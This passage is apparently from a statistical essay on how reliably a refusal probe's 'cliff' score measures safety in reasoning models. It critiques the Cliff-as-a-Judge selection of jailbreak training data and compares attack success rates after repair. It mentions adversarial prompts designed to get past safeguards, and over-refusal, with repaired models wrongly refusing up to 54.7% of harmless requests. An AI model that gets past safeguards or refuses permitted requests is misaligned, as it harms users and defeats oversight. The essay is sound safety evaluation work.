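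Differences remain hard to measure reliably when the true scores of the two parts are highly correlated. If the parts have equal spreads, a true correlation of 0.9, and reliabilities of 0.9, their difference has a reliability of 0.47. Both parts would need reliabilities of about 0.96 to bring the difference above 0.7.

Collins (1996), in *Is reliability obsolete?*, questioned whether reliability is relevant to measuring change. In Collins's example, everyone gains the same amount and the test measures it precisely, yet the reliability formula doesn't reflect that precision. Williams and Zimmerman corrected one detail in their reply, *Commentary on the Commentaries of Collins and Humphreys*. In this example, reliability is undefined (zero divided by zero) if there is no error, and exactly zero if there is any. They accepted the larger point and extended it to single tests. For example, if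 six people all have a true score of 100 and errors smaller than a billionth of a point, the test's reliability is zero.

A low reliability for D could mean that the readings are noisy, or that the researcher has measured a nearly uniform drop very accurately. The standard error of measurement, the typical size of the error in one score, distinguishes the two cases.

### Effects that nearly everyone shows

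Experimental psychologists met the same problem when they began using laboratory tasks to compare individuals. In the Stroop task, people name the colour a word is printed in, and they are slower when the word names a different colour. The effect is so dependable that every attempt to reproduce it in one large replication project succeeded. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) tested whether such effects also rank people consistently. Across three studies, they gave students seven well-known tasks and retested them about three weeks later.

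One was the flanker task, in which people report the direction of an arrow while the symbols above and below it point the same way (congruent) or the opposite way (incongruent). The score is the extra time that people need on incongruent trials. These are the results from the first study:

| Measure | Reliability | Standard error of measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Time on congruent trials | 0.74 | 24 ms |
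| Time on incongruent trials | 0.66 | 32 ms |
| Difference | 0.40 | 15 ms |

The difference has the smallest error of the three but the lowest reliability, because people differ much less in the extra time they need than in their overall speed. In the second study, the error of the difference was again 15 ms, but its reliability was 0.57, which suggests that the second group of students differed more from one another. Some other tasks had even lower reliability, including 0.22 for one measure of how strongly people associate small numbers with the left and large ones with the right.

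Hedge and colleagues attribute the paradox to how experimenters choose tasks. An effect is easiest to replicate when everyone shows it to a similar degree, so the tasks that became popular are those on which people differ little. The same may be true of refusal cliffs. If a model's refusal signal drops on nearly every harmful prompt, the average drop will be easy to reproduce, but D may still be a poor measure of which prompts produce the largest drops.

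#### Later replies to the paradox

Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) analysed 24 inhibition tasks in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* and found that the noise in single trials was about eight times as large as the true differences between people. They argue that a task's reliability can only be stated for a given number of trials, because averaging more trials reduces the error. The reliability of D likewise depends on how many traces the researcher averages for each prompt.

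Low reliability also weakens correlations with other measures. The usual formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose D has a reliability of 0.54 and a true correlation of 0.5 with how often a model gives harmful answers to a prompt, and the measure of harmful answers has a reliability of 0.8. The observed correlation would average about 0.33. A researcher can try to correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, but the result can be very unstable. When Rouder and colleagues simulated realistic experiments with a true correlation of 0.80, the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. Hierarchical models, which estimate trial noise and differences between people at the same time, did better but were still imprecise.

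In *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks*, Kucina, Wells and colleagues (2023) tried to improve reliability by changing the tasks themselves. They made the distracting information harder to ignore and, on a third of the trials, asked for a second response based on it. A redesigned flanker task and a combination of two other tasks each measured individual differences reliably in fewer than 100 trials.

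Kucina and colleagues calculate that standard tasks require 420 trials to reach a reliability of 0.8. But their formula squares the reliability, even though they define it as a share of variance. Under that definition, 420 trials give a reliability of 0.64, and reaching 0.8 would take about 950.

More data can be enough without a redesign. *Replicate Me if You Can* reports that some well-established reading effects, such as the word-length effect, also distinguished consistently between readers, and attributes this to the roughly 2,000 words each person read per session.

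Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, argues that there is no real paradox, because researchers use "reliability" for both the amount of error and the share of variance that isn't error, and only the amount of error has to be low for an effect to replicate. Krajcsi also doubts that robust effects are generally unreliable, because the studies that found this pattern mostly chose tasks scored as differences, which tend to be less reliable than their parts, and nobody has yet tested a representative sample of tasks. But D is also a difference, so this doubt gives no reason to expect D to be reliable.

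### What changes when one part is a maximum

The formula assumes that the errors in the peak and the endpoint are unrelated. In D, both come from the same probe applied to the same trace, so they may share errors. Cronbach and Furby call such measurements "linked", as when one observer makes both, and show that the difference between linked measurements can have a different reliability from the difference between independent ones.

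In the second row of the table, the correlation is 0.8 and the formula gives a reliability of 0.50. If the errors in X and Y correlate 0.5, they account for 0.05 of the covariance, which leaves 0.75 for the true scores. The shared error partly cancels in the subtraction, so the error variance of the difference is 0.1 instead of 0.2. Its true variance is 0.3, so the reliability is 0.75. If the errors instead correlate −0.5, the reliability is only 0.25.

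The flanker results show how large this effect can be. If the errors of 24 and 32 ms had been independent, the difference would have had a standard error of 40 ms, but it was actually 15 ms. Someone who was slower than usual in one session was presumably slower on both kinds of trial, so the subtraction removed most of that shared error. If a probe reads too high throughout a trace, that error would cancel in D in the same way.

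A researcher can measure the shared error by correlating the peak from one trace with the endpoint from another trace of the same prompt. If errors are independent between traces, this correlation reflects only the true scores, so the researcher can use it to calculate the true variance of the difference. The total variance calculation uses the ordinary correlation, where both values come from the same trace.

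#### The peak has to be found again each time

The position of the peak also changes from one repetition to the next. The formula still works if X is the maximum itself and its reliability is estimated by repeating the search for it, but not if the researcher uses the reliability of a reading at a fixed position.

Suppose each prompt has a flat signal of 100 readings with independent normal errors, and the signal's level varies across prompts with the same standard deviation as the errors. A reading at any fixed position has a reliability of 0.50. The maximum has a reliability of 0.84, because the maximum of many readings varies less than a single reading does. Since each signal is flat, subtracting the endpoint cancels the level, so D contains only error and its reliability is zero. Using 0.50 in the formula as the reliability of both the maximum and the endpoint would give about −0.37,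 which is impossible because reliability is a share of variance.

The true score of a maximum is the average maximum over repetitions. It includes the bias from taking a maximum, so it is not the same as the highest true value in the signal.

#### Saturated peaks

When nearly every trace has a peak close to 1, D is nearly 1 minus the endpoint, and its reliability is nearly that of the endpoint. Suppose the peaks have a standard deviation of 0.02 and a reliability of 0.3, the endpoints have a standard deviation of 0.25 and a reliability of 0.8, and peaks and endpoints correlate at 0.3. The formula gives D a reliability of 0.79. But D correlates at −0.997 with the endpoint, so its high reliability is almost no evidence of how well the researcher measured the peak or the fall.

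Hedge and colleagues found a milder case in their error rates. People made few mistakes on congruent flanker trials, so the difference in errors mostly reflected the incongruent trials. In the second study, the difference had a reliability of 0.72, higher than that of either part. Response times varied widely on both kinds of trial, and their difference was less reliable than either part.

Saturation also stops shared errors from cancelling. If a probe's weighted sum is 1 too high throughout a trace, a peak of 0.95 becomes 0.98, while an endpoint of 0.50 becomes 0.73. D falls from 0.45 to 0.25, although the difference between the two sums hasn't changed. Comparing the reliability of D before and after applying the logistic function would show how much this matters in a given dataset.

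#### Reliable scores that measure something else

A bias that recurs in every repetition counts as true variance, and differences in trace length can produce such a bias. Suppose no signal drops, but half the prompts produce traces of 100 readings and the other half traces of 10,000. With independent normal errors of standard deviation σ, D averages 2.51σ for the short traces and 3.85σ for the long ones. Its reliability across all prompts is about 0.28, and averaging ten traces per prompt raises this to about 0.80. The averaged scores would then reliably distinguish prompts with long traces from those with short ones, even though no signal drops in either group.

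Noise levels can have the same effect. If a probe's readings are always noisier on prompts with technical vocabulary, those prompts will have higher D scores each time, even if the underlying signal is flat. Averaging over more traces makes the ranking more consistent but no more valid.

### A warning from LLM judges

Researchers who use one language model to grade another's output have begun to borrow reliability statistics from psychology and to misread them in some of the same ways. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge short science answers against checklists of ten statements. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdict on every statement was known. For the 180 answers with usable verdicts, Zhu computed KR-20, which measures how consistently a set of yes-or-no items ranks the things it scores.

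KR-20 was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. The model got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong, so treating 0.52 as the judge's reliability would mean giving a perfect judge the same rating. The coefficient mostly reflected how much the answers differed from one another. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing how widely the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

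Consistent errors can even raise the coefficient. When Zhu added random errors to the correct verdicts at the judge's measured error rates, KR-20 averaged 0.470. The judge's real errors clustered within particular questions and answers, which brought KR-20 back up to 0.522. If a judge wrongly credits the same answer on several statements, that answer looks consistently good.

Zhu explains that with only one judge and one wording of its instructions, the data cannot separate the judge's contribution from that of the answers. Similarly, a reliability coefficient from only one refusal probe cannot separate the probe's errors from real differences between prompts. Separating them requires several probes with different errors, or labels that give the correct reading.

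Zhu recommends reporting every coefficient next to its value for error-free verdicts, the "gold-computed null". Nobody has error-free readings of a refusal signal, but a researcher can simulate flat signals with the same trace lengths and noise levels as the real traces and compute the reliability of D on those. If the reliability is 0.28 for the simulated scores and 0.30 for the real ones, there is little evidence that D distinguishes prompts by the true fall in their signals.

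Fixed standards for reliability are risky for a similar reason. One of the papers that Zhu reviews treats models with a reliability under 0.7 as unfit to judge, but reliability also depends on how much the graded samples differ. A probe could fail that standard on a set of similar prompts and pass it on a more varied set without becoming more accurate.

### Repeating the whole measurement

The most direct way to measure the reliability of D is to compute it again from the beginning:

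1. Decide what counts as a repetition, which depends on the claim. To rank prompts by their tendency to drop, this means at least a new trace for each prompt, and preferably a newly trained probe as well.
2. Produce at least two independent replicates for every prompt.
3. Run the whole calculation on each replicate, including any smoothing, the search for the peak and the choice of endpoint. Do not carry over the position of the peak.
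4. Correlate the scores from the two replicates across prompts, or compute an intraclass correlation if there are more than two. Resample whole prompts to obtain a confidence interval.
5. Compute the standard error of measurement. With two replicates, this is the standard deviation of the differences between paired scores, divided by √2.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for the peak and the endpoint separately.

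Splitting one trace into odd and even tokens and computing D from each half can overstate reliability, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context and the halves therefore share errors. Hedge and colleagues found a similar problem in a task that measures how quickly people can stop a response. Comparing odd and even trials from one session gave reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.89, but comparing the two sessions gave only 0.36 and 0.49. They attribute part of the gap to the way the task adjusts its difficulty from trial to trial.

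The correlation and the standard error answer different questions, so a researcher should report both. Suppose D has a standard deviation of 0.20 across 200 harmful prompts, and its scores on two traces correlate 0.54. The standard error of measurement is

0.20 × √(1 − 0.54) = 0.14

If the errors are roughly normal and equally large for all prompts, two prompts with the same true score will get single-trace scores within about 0.38 of each other 95% of the time. Ranking a prompt with a D of 0.45 above one with a D of 0.35 therefore means very little.

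If the prompts' true drops varied less, the standard error would be the same but the correlation would be lower. Researchers who report a reliability therefore have to describe the prompts, including how they chose them and the standard deviation of the prompts' scores. They should also give the number of traces averaged per prompt and the range of trace lengths.

The separate reliabilities of the peak and the endpoint help explain why the reliability of D is high or low. If both parts are reliable and D is not, the prompts probably differ more in the overall level of the signal than in how far it drops. If D is about as reliable as the endpoint and correlates almost perfectly with it, the peak is probably saturated. Neither the correlation nor the standard error can reveal a bias that affects every replicate equally, so the comparison with simulated flat signals is still needed.

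Karatoprak Ersen, Lee and Yarbrough (2025), in *Reliability of Difference Scores Obtained from Nested Data*, note that professional standards in educational testing call for reporting the reliability of differences whenever someone interprets them and acts on them. In their data, 1,517 students of 89 teachers in 32 school districts took the same questionnaire before and after a programme. When they estimated the reliability of a district's average gain but left out the variation between teachers or between students, they underestimated the error and so overestimated the reliability.

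Sets of harmful prompts often have several templates for each kind of harm and many prompts built from each template. A researcher who compares the average D of different kinds of harm should therefore include the variation between templates, between prompts and between traces in the error estimate. With only two or three templates for each kind, even thousands of traces would leave the averages uncertain, because a new template could change them.

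## Selecting examples by their scores

A prompt can have one of the largest D scores because its signal fell especially far, because errors happened to raise its score, or both. Errors average out over a whole dataset but not over the top of a ranking, because a large upward error makes an example more likely to rank there. If the researcher measures the selected examples again, their scores will usually be lower.

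### Regression to the mean

Francis Galton described this effect in the 1880s, after comparing the heights of adults with those of their parents. Children of unusually tall parents tended to be tall, but on average they were only about two thirds as far above the mean as their parents. Unusually tall children also had parents who were, on average, closer to the mean than the children were, so no force was pulling each generation towards the middle. The effect appears whenever two measurements are imperfectly correlated and someone selects cases that are extreme on one of them.

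The psychologist Truman Kelley applied the idea to test scores in the 1920s. The straight line that best predicts true scores from observed scores has the slope

slope = covariance of true and observed scores / variance of observed scores

If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, they add nothing to the covariance, which then equals the variance of the true scores. The slope is therefore the true variance divided by the observed variance, which is the reliability. The errors average zero, so true and observed scores have the same mean, and the line passes through it:

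expected true score = mean + reliability × (observed score − mean)

Suppose 40,000 prompts have D scores with a mean of 0.30, a standard deviation of 0.20 and a reliability of 0.5, and a researcher selects the 700 highest, or 1.75%. If the scores are roughly normal, the cut-off is 0.72 and the selected prompts average 0.79, which is 2.47 standard deviations above the mean. Their expected true score is 0.30 + 0.5 × (0.79 − 0.30), or about 0.55, so new traces from the same model on the same 700 prompts would average about 0.55.

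Economists call this kind of disappointment the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win and overpay.

The true score of D includes the bias from taking a maximum, so a group whose D averages 0.55 when measured again may have had a much smaller real drop. The normal distribution is also only an approximation, because it would put about 7% of these scores below zero, and D cannot be negative.

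### How often the ranking is right

The same assumptions give the chance that two examples are in the right order. Write ρ for the reliability and s for the standard deviation of the observed scores. Once the researcher knows an example's observed score, its true score still has a variance of ρ(1 − ρ)s², so the difference between two true scores has twice that variance. If the observed scores differ by d standard deviations, the true scores differ by ρ·d·s on average, and

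chance of the right order = Φ(d × √(ρ / (2(1 − ρ))))

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. The table applies this to two scores one standard deviation apart. It also shows what happens to the 700 selected prompts on a second measurement.

| Reliability | Average when selected | Average when measured again | Share selected again | Chance of the right order, one SD apart |
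|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 8% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 16% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 41% | 92% |

At a reliability of 0.5, a researcher who repeated the whole selection with new traces would replace 84% of the selected prompts. The choice between prompts near the cut-off is almost arbitrary, since two prompts with scores of 0.73 and 0.71 are in the right order only 53% of the time.

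### Which errors get selected

An error in D is the error in the peak minus the error in the endpoint, so selecting large scores favours peaks that came out too high and endpoints that came out too low. The less precise of the two contributes more to the resulting excess. For a flat signal of 100 readings with independent normal errors, the last reading accounts for about 84% of the error variance in D. If the errors in the worked example were split this way, the selected scores would be about 0.25 too high on average, with 0.21 from low endpoints and 0.04 from high peaks. This excess adds to the ordinary bias of the maximum, which affects every score.

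Selection also favours long traces. Even if no signal drops, D averages 1.34σ higher in traces of 10,000 readings than in traces of 100, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. With equal numbers of each length, about 95% of the traces in the top 1.75% by D would be long.

Differences in noise affect the selection even more. If all traces have 100 readings but σ is 0.10 in half of them and 0.15 in the other half, more than 99% of the selected examples come from the noisier half. With the plateau-to-end score, noisier traces would still make up about 92% of the selection, because they produce more extreme scores in both directions.

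### How stable other selection scores are

Researchers were ranking training examples by a model's internal signals years before the refusal cliff, and several have measured how much the rankings change from run to run. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) introduced two scores for image classifiers. EL2N measures how far the network's predicted probabilities are from the correct answer, and GraNd measures how much training on an example would change the network's weights. Using EL2N scores averaged over ten networks early in training, the researchers could discard half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, without losing accuracy.

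GraNd scores had to be averaged over several networks to be reliable. Scores from a single untrained network had a rank correlation of about 0.75 with the average over ten. If we treat that as an ordinary correlation, a single network's scores have a reliability of 0.51 if the ten include that network and 0.60 if they do not. Averaging ten would raise the reliability above 0.9. Averaging made the ranking repeatable, but a corrected version of the paper reports that GraNd scores from untrained networks select examples poorly. A software bug had produced the good results in the original version.

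Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 40 times and compared many such scores. Even when they averaged each score over five runs, the median change in an example's rank between two sets of five runs was 3–10% of the dataset, depending on the score. When they split the data at the median score, 5–20% of the examples fell in different halves in the two sets.

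Selecting the extreme top of a ranking is much less stable than splitting it in half. If two sets of normally distributed scores place 20% of examples in different halves, their correlation is about 0.81, and their top 1.75% would share only about 42% of examples.

Kwok and colleagues also found that scores generally varied more between runs for harder examples, which researchers usually want to select. Combining different scores did not help much. A single component accounted for about 85% of the variation among the scores, but ranking examples by it was about as unstable as ranking them by a typical single score.

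In language models, two sets of scores can also rank examples similarly overall but disagree about which belong at the top. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (Su, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studied LESS, which scores a training example by how closely the weight change it would produce matches the change that would improve a chosen task. The paper compared scores based on weight changes from an earlier point in training with fully recomputed scores. The rank correlations were between 0.952 and 0.991, but the older scores missed 10–22% of the examples in the recomputed top tenth.

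The wording of the target task can matter more. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* takes five variants of the same validation examples and compares the top 5% of training data that each selects.

This 2026 paper measures overlap as the number of examples that two selections share, divided by the number that appear in either. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, the variants differed only in the wording of the instructions, and LESS's selections overlapped by 22.64% for one model and 18.47% for another. Two selections therefore shared only about 37% of their examples for the first model and 31% for the second.

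Training is another source of variation. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, found that the random starting weights and the composition of batches often outweigh the influence of a single training example. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, add that an average over runs can hide important differences in how consistent an effect is. They compare a training example whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1% with one whose removal raises it by 1% in one run out of ten, which gives the same average effect. Similarly, a prompt whose refusal signal drops by 0.10 in every trace has the same average as one whose signal drops by 0.80 in one trace out of eight, but the second prompt may be the greater safety concern.

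### Cliff-as-a-Judge

Yin and colleagues used the refusal cliff to choose training data for repairing unsafe reasoning models, in a method called Cliff-as-a-Judge. They took about 40,000 examples from WildJailbreak, which contains both plain harmful requests and adversarial ones designed to get past a model's safeguards. They scored each example by D, kept the 700 with the largest scores, and fine-tuned the models on those 700.

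They compared this with training on all the data, on examples picked by keyword matching, and on examples picked by LlamaGuard, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The table gives attack success rates for the two distilled models.

| Training data | Examples | JailbreakBench, 8B | JailbreakBench, 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B | WildJailbreak, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0 | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
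| All examples | about 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Keyword matching | about 21,600 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| LLM judge | about 5,600 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Largest cliff | 700 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The 700 examples removed most of the vulnerability, but attack success rates were somewhat higher than with the full dataset in all four columns, and higher than with the LLM judge's examples in three. Regression to the mean cannot explain the improvement on JailbreakBench, because Yin and colleagues did not choose those test prompts for their high scores.

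The models also kept more of their general ability when trained on only the selected examples. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 8B model scored 42.7% before the repair, 41.7% after training on the 700 examples and 40.7% after training on all 40,000. Yin and colleagues credit the quality of the selected examples, but the smaller set also meant less training. With one pass in batches of four, 700 examples gave 175 updates to the weights and 40,000 gave about 10,000, so any 700 examples might have done equally little damage.

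#### The missing comparisons

These results show that 700 examples with large cliffs are enough for a substantial repair, but every alternative used at least eight times as many examples, so we can't tell whether the cliff was a good way to choose them. A comparison with 700 random examples from the same dataset would test this. Yin and colleagues do not report one among their baselines or in their appendices on the probe and the fine-tuning.

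There is also no comparison set of the 700 examples with the lowest final readings. If most peaks are saturated near 1, selecting by lowest final reading would choose nearly the same examples as selecting by peak-minus-endpoint score, and the earlier readings would contribute little to the selection.

Other research suggests that random safety examples could do well. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tried 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 safety examples and found about 1,000 sufficient for strong safety performance. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) compares selected and random safety examples directly, in a different setting where the aim was to keep a model safe during fine-tuning:

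| Safety examples added | Attack success, random | Attack success, selected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 58% | about 58% |
| 150 | 27.39% | 20.39% |
| 500 | 8.70% | 7.79% |

Selection made a noticeable difference with 150 examples, but with 500, random examples achieved about 98% of the reduction that selected ones did. If the same were true of the distilled models, most of the improvement from Cliff-as-a-Judge would come from having 700 safety examples, regardless of how they were chosen.

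Studies of ordinary fine-tuning also suggest that random selection is hard to beat. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) tested existing methods by selecting 10,000 examples from large, varied datasets. None consistently beat random selection by more than one percentage point, and most results fell within the range of five random selections. *Chasing Random* (2024) reports that methods which work in one setup can do worse than random selection in another. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025), however, a method called RDS+ beat balanced random selection, most clearly when it selected less data. Since 700 examples is a small selection, the cliff could plausibly help too, but only a direct comparison can show whether it does.

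That comparison would need several training runs for each method. When Su and colleagues retrained a model on an identical selection of mathematical and general examples, its accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of 4.25 percentage points across runs. The difference between two runs would then have a standard deviation of about 6 points, even if both used the same data. Attack success rates may vary less, but if their standard deviation were 2 points, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points would still require about 16 runs per method.

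The test should also include harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, models trained without benign examples had attack success rates of only 1.3–2.0%, but wrongly refused up to 54.7% of harmless requests. The results for Cliff-as-a-Judge cover attack success and two tests of knowledge and reasoning, but not refusals of harmless requests.

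### Why a noisy selection can still be useful

A ranking that is wrong about many individual examples can still produce a group with much larger true drops than the rest. For normal scores and a selection of 1.75%,

average true score of the group = mean + 2.47 × √reliability × SD of true scores

In the worked example, the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.14 and an overall mean of 0.30. Selecting examples with a perfect measurement would give a group with an average true score of 0.65. Selecting them with the actual measurement, which has a reliability of 0.5, gives an average of 0.55. That is 71% of the possible gain over the overall mean, although only 16% of the group would be selected again. Training uses all 700 examples together, so it depends more on the group than on any one example's rank.

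This only helps if examples with larger true drops are better for training, and the highest-scoring examples are not always the best. Paul and colleagues found that leaving out a small share of the highest-scoring images improved accuracy. When they kept only a small part of the dataset, choosing the highest-scoring images sharply reduced accuracy. They suspected that the selected images no longer covered the full variety of the data.

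Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) tested this explanation in language models in *Rethinking Data Selection*. They ranked examples from three question-answering datasets by five measures of difficulty, such as how improbable the text was under the model. Random selection often worked as well as selecting by these measures, or better. To measure coverage, they grouped the examples by their activations and compared how the selected examples and the full dataset were spread over the groups. Accuracy after training tended to be lower when the two distributions differed more, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Taking one example from each group did at least as well as random selection.

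Noise can therefore help a selection by accident, because random errors bring in examples that an exact ranking would have left out, which makes the group more varied. An experiment by Su and colleagues shows the danger of an exact ranking most clearly. To improve results on the mathematics test GSM8K, they used LESS to select 1,000 examples from an equal mixture of mathematics problems and general instructions. In all three repetitions, LESS selected only mathematics problems, almost all with prompts of similar length. The trained models averaged 26.3%, compared with 38.9% after random selection. When the team used the same scores but required equal numbers from each source and an even spread of prompt lengths, the average rose to 55.3%.

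Similar quotas would suit D, since they would stop long traces from filling the selection. They could also set the shares of plain and adversarial requests, whose traces may differ in length and noise.

### Shrinking the scores

Kelley's formula also corrects observed scores by pulling each one towards the mean, which statisticians call shrinkage. In the worked example, a prompt with an observed D of 0.80 gets an estimate of 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.50, or 0.55. The average estimate for the selected prompts matches the average that a second measurement would give.

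If all scores have the same reliability, shrinkage changes their size but not their order, so the researcher would select the same 700 prompts. The order can change when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose one prompt has a D of 0.80 from a single trace and another has an average D of 0.70 from five traces. Averaging five traces raises the reliability from 0.5 to 0.83, so the second prompt's estimate is 0.63, higher than the first prompt's 0.55.

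Empirical Bayes methods generalise this approach. They use the whole dataset to estimate how true scores are distributed, then combine that distribution with the amount of error in each score. Accounting for each score's error matters if large D scores are also noisier, as Kwok and colleagues found for difficult images, because the largest scores then need more shrinkage than a single reliability would suggest.

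Longer traces tend to have higher maxima, and shrinkage does not remove this effect because it recurs in every repetition. Before shrinking the scores, the researcher should subtract the average D of flat signals with the same length and noise level.

A shrunken score is also a poor test of whether one signal dropped. Maassen explains in *The Reliability-Weighted Measure of Individual Change as an Indicator of Reliable Change* that this estimate minimises the average squared error over a population but is biased for a given individual. A prompt with a true D of 0.80 would get estimates averaging 0.55, however many times the researcher repeated the single-trace measurement. Maassen also examined an index that used shrunken scores to decide whether individual therapy patients had reliably changed. If the average patient improved a great deal and the scores were unreliable, the index could classify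 a patient who had got worse as reliably improved. For probe scores, a prompt with no true drop would likewise get an estimate of 0.15 in the worked example, because the other prompts had an average D of 0.30.

### Measuring the selected examples again

The simplest way to find out how much of a group's score was luck is to select examples using one set of traces and score them on another. The researcher generates one trace for each of the 40,000 prompts, selects 700 prompts, then generates new traces for those 700 and reports only the new scores. This adds less than 2% to the number of traces. Ideally, the second measurement also uses a newly trained probe with different errors.

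A researcher with more computing power could also use the extra traces to improve the selection. Averaging two traces for every prompt raises the reliability from 0.5 to 0.67 and the expected true score of the top 700 from 0.55 to 0.58. Averaging five raises the expected true score to 0.62. But once the new traces are used for selection, their scores are inflated too, so an unbiased evaluation needs another set of traces.

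*Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) describes the same problem in methods that choose examples during training. If a method judges an example against the batch that contains it, the example helps set its own standard and looks too good. The paper proposes leaving each example out of the standard used to judge it. In one test, methods that didn't do this lost more performance than random selection did.

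### Testing a repair with a control group

Regression to the mean can make ineffective fine-tuning look successful. Suppose a researcher selects the 700 prompts with an average D of 0.79, fine-tunes the model and measures D on the same prompts again. The average would fall to 0.55 even if the fine-tuning had done nothing.

Patients often enter a medical trial when their symptoms are unusually bad, so many would improve without treatment. Researchers therefore leave some patients untreated and measure the treatment's effect as the difference between the two groups. With language models, the control can use the same prompts, because the researcher still has the original model. The researcher generates new traces from both the original and the repaired model and compares their scores. If the original model averages 0.55 on the new traces and the repaired one 0.40, the repair lowered D by 0.15,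 not by the 0.39 that a before-and-after comparison would suggest.

The researcher should compare both models on new traces, because the original traces were used to select the prompts. Fine-tuning also changes the model's activations, so a probe trained on the original model may give scores that are too high or too low on the repaired one. A lower D could therefore come from a change in the probe's accuracy, and the researcher should check the probe on labelled answers from the repaired model before crediting the repair.

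## Comparing and ranking models

Comparing two models' average scores involves less random error than ranking individual prompts, but averaging does not reduce the maximum bias in D. The mean of 500 scores has a random error about 22 times smaller than that of a single score. The maximum bias, however, raises every prompt's score by a similar amount, so it raises the mean by about that amount too.

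### A difference without a drop

Suppose two models have flat refusal signals, with independent normal noise at each token. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the units of a probe's weighted sum before the logistic function. One model writes 200 tokens per prompt and the other writes 2,000. Longer traces are more likely to include a very high noise value, so the peak-minus-endpoint score D averages 1.37 logits for the first model and 1.72 for the second.

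| Prompts per model | Difference in average D | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.107 | 3 |
| 500 | 0.34 | 0.034 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 0.011 | 32 |

With 500 prompts, any standard test would show the second model's signal falling further, although neither signal falls. Using more prompts would only make this false result look more certain.

Yin and colleagues compared ten reasoning models mainly through average curves, which largely avoid this bias. Averaging each model's D scores would not.

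### What has to match

Trace length is one of several properties that can give two models with flat signals different scores. Each row of the table changes one property from a baseline of 1,000 tokens and noise of 0.5 logits.

| Property | First model | Second model | Average D, first | Average D, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 200 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 1.37 | 1.72 |
| Noise level | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
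| Layers searched, at a single token | 28 | 64 | 1.01 | 1.17 |
| Probe's reaction to the closing template | none | 0.3 lower | 1.62 | 1.92 |
| Length of the probe's weight vector | 1 | 1.5 | 1.62 | 2.43 |

A 20% difference in noise matters about as much as a tenfold difference in trace length. Searching more layers would usually have a smaller effect than the table indicates, because neighbouring layers share much of their error.

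The probe's scale is the hardest of these properties to notice. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes a probe's weighted sum as the distance between an activation and the probe's decision boundary, multiplied by the length of the weight vector. Two probes with the same boundary classify every example identically, but the one with the longer weight vector produces larger scores and larger falls.

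The length of a probe's weight vector depends partly on arbitrary training settings. Yin and colleagues' probe has several thousand weights but only 256 training examples, so some boundary will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, and lengthening the vector then always improves the fit. Its final length depends on when training stops (here, after five passes through the data) or on any penalty for large weights. A reading of 0.9 may therefore correspond to a 95% refusal rate in one model and a 70% rate in another, even if both probes distinguish refusals from compliances equally well.

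### Probabilities or logits

The choice between probabilities and logits can reverse the order of two models:

| Model | Peak | Endpoint | Fall in probability | Fall in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 3.21 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.25 |

Model B falls further in probability, but model A falls further in logits, because the logistic function compresses differences near the top of the probability scale.

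The better scale depends on the claim. If both probes are well calibrated, probabilities suit claims about behaviour, because they show that model B has gone from probably refusing to probably complying, while model A will still probably refuse. Logits suit claims about the model's internals, because the contributions of its components add up in the weighted sum. Yin and colleagues use probabilities for the cliff and logits for the attention heads, so adding the heads' contributions does not give the height of the cliff.

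It is also easier to correct for a probe's scale in logits. Doubling a probe's weights and constant doubles every fall in logits. In probabilities, the effect depends on where the fall starts. A fall from 2 logits to 0 is 0.38 in probability, and doubling both values raises it to 0.48. A fall from 3 logits to 1 is 0.22, but doubling both values lowers it to 0.12. Researchers who compare models should report falls in both logits and probabilities, and if the order of the models changes, they should say which measure their claim is about.

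### Making scores comparable

A researcher can use the same number of positions from every trace to remove the effect of length. In the opening example, drawing 200 positions at random from each 2,000-token trace would bring both averages to 1.37. But if neighbouring errors are correlated, the errors at positions scattered over a long trace are closer to independent than those at 200 consecutive tokens, so the longer traces would keep some of their advantage. Taking a block of 200 consecutive tokens from each long trace avoids this, but the block covers only a tenth of the trace and may miss the true peak.

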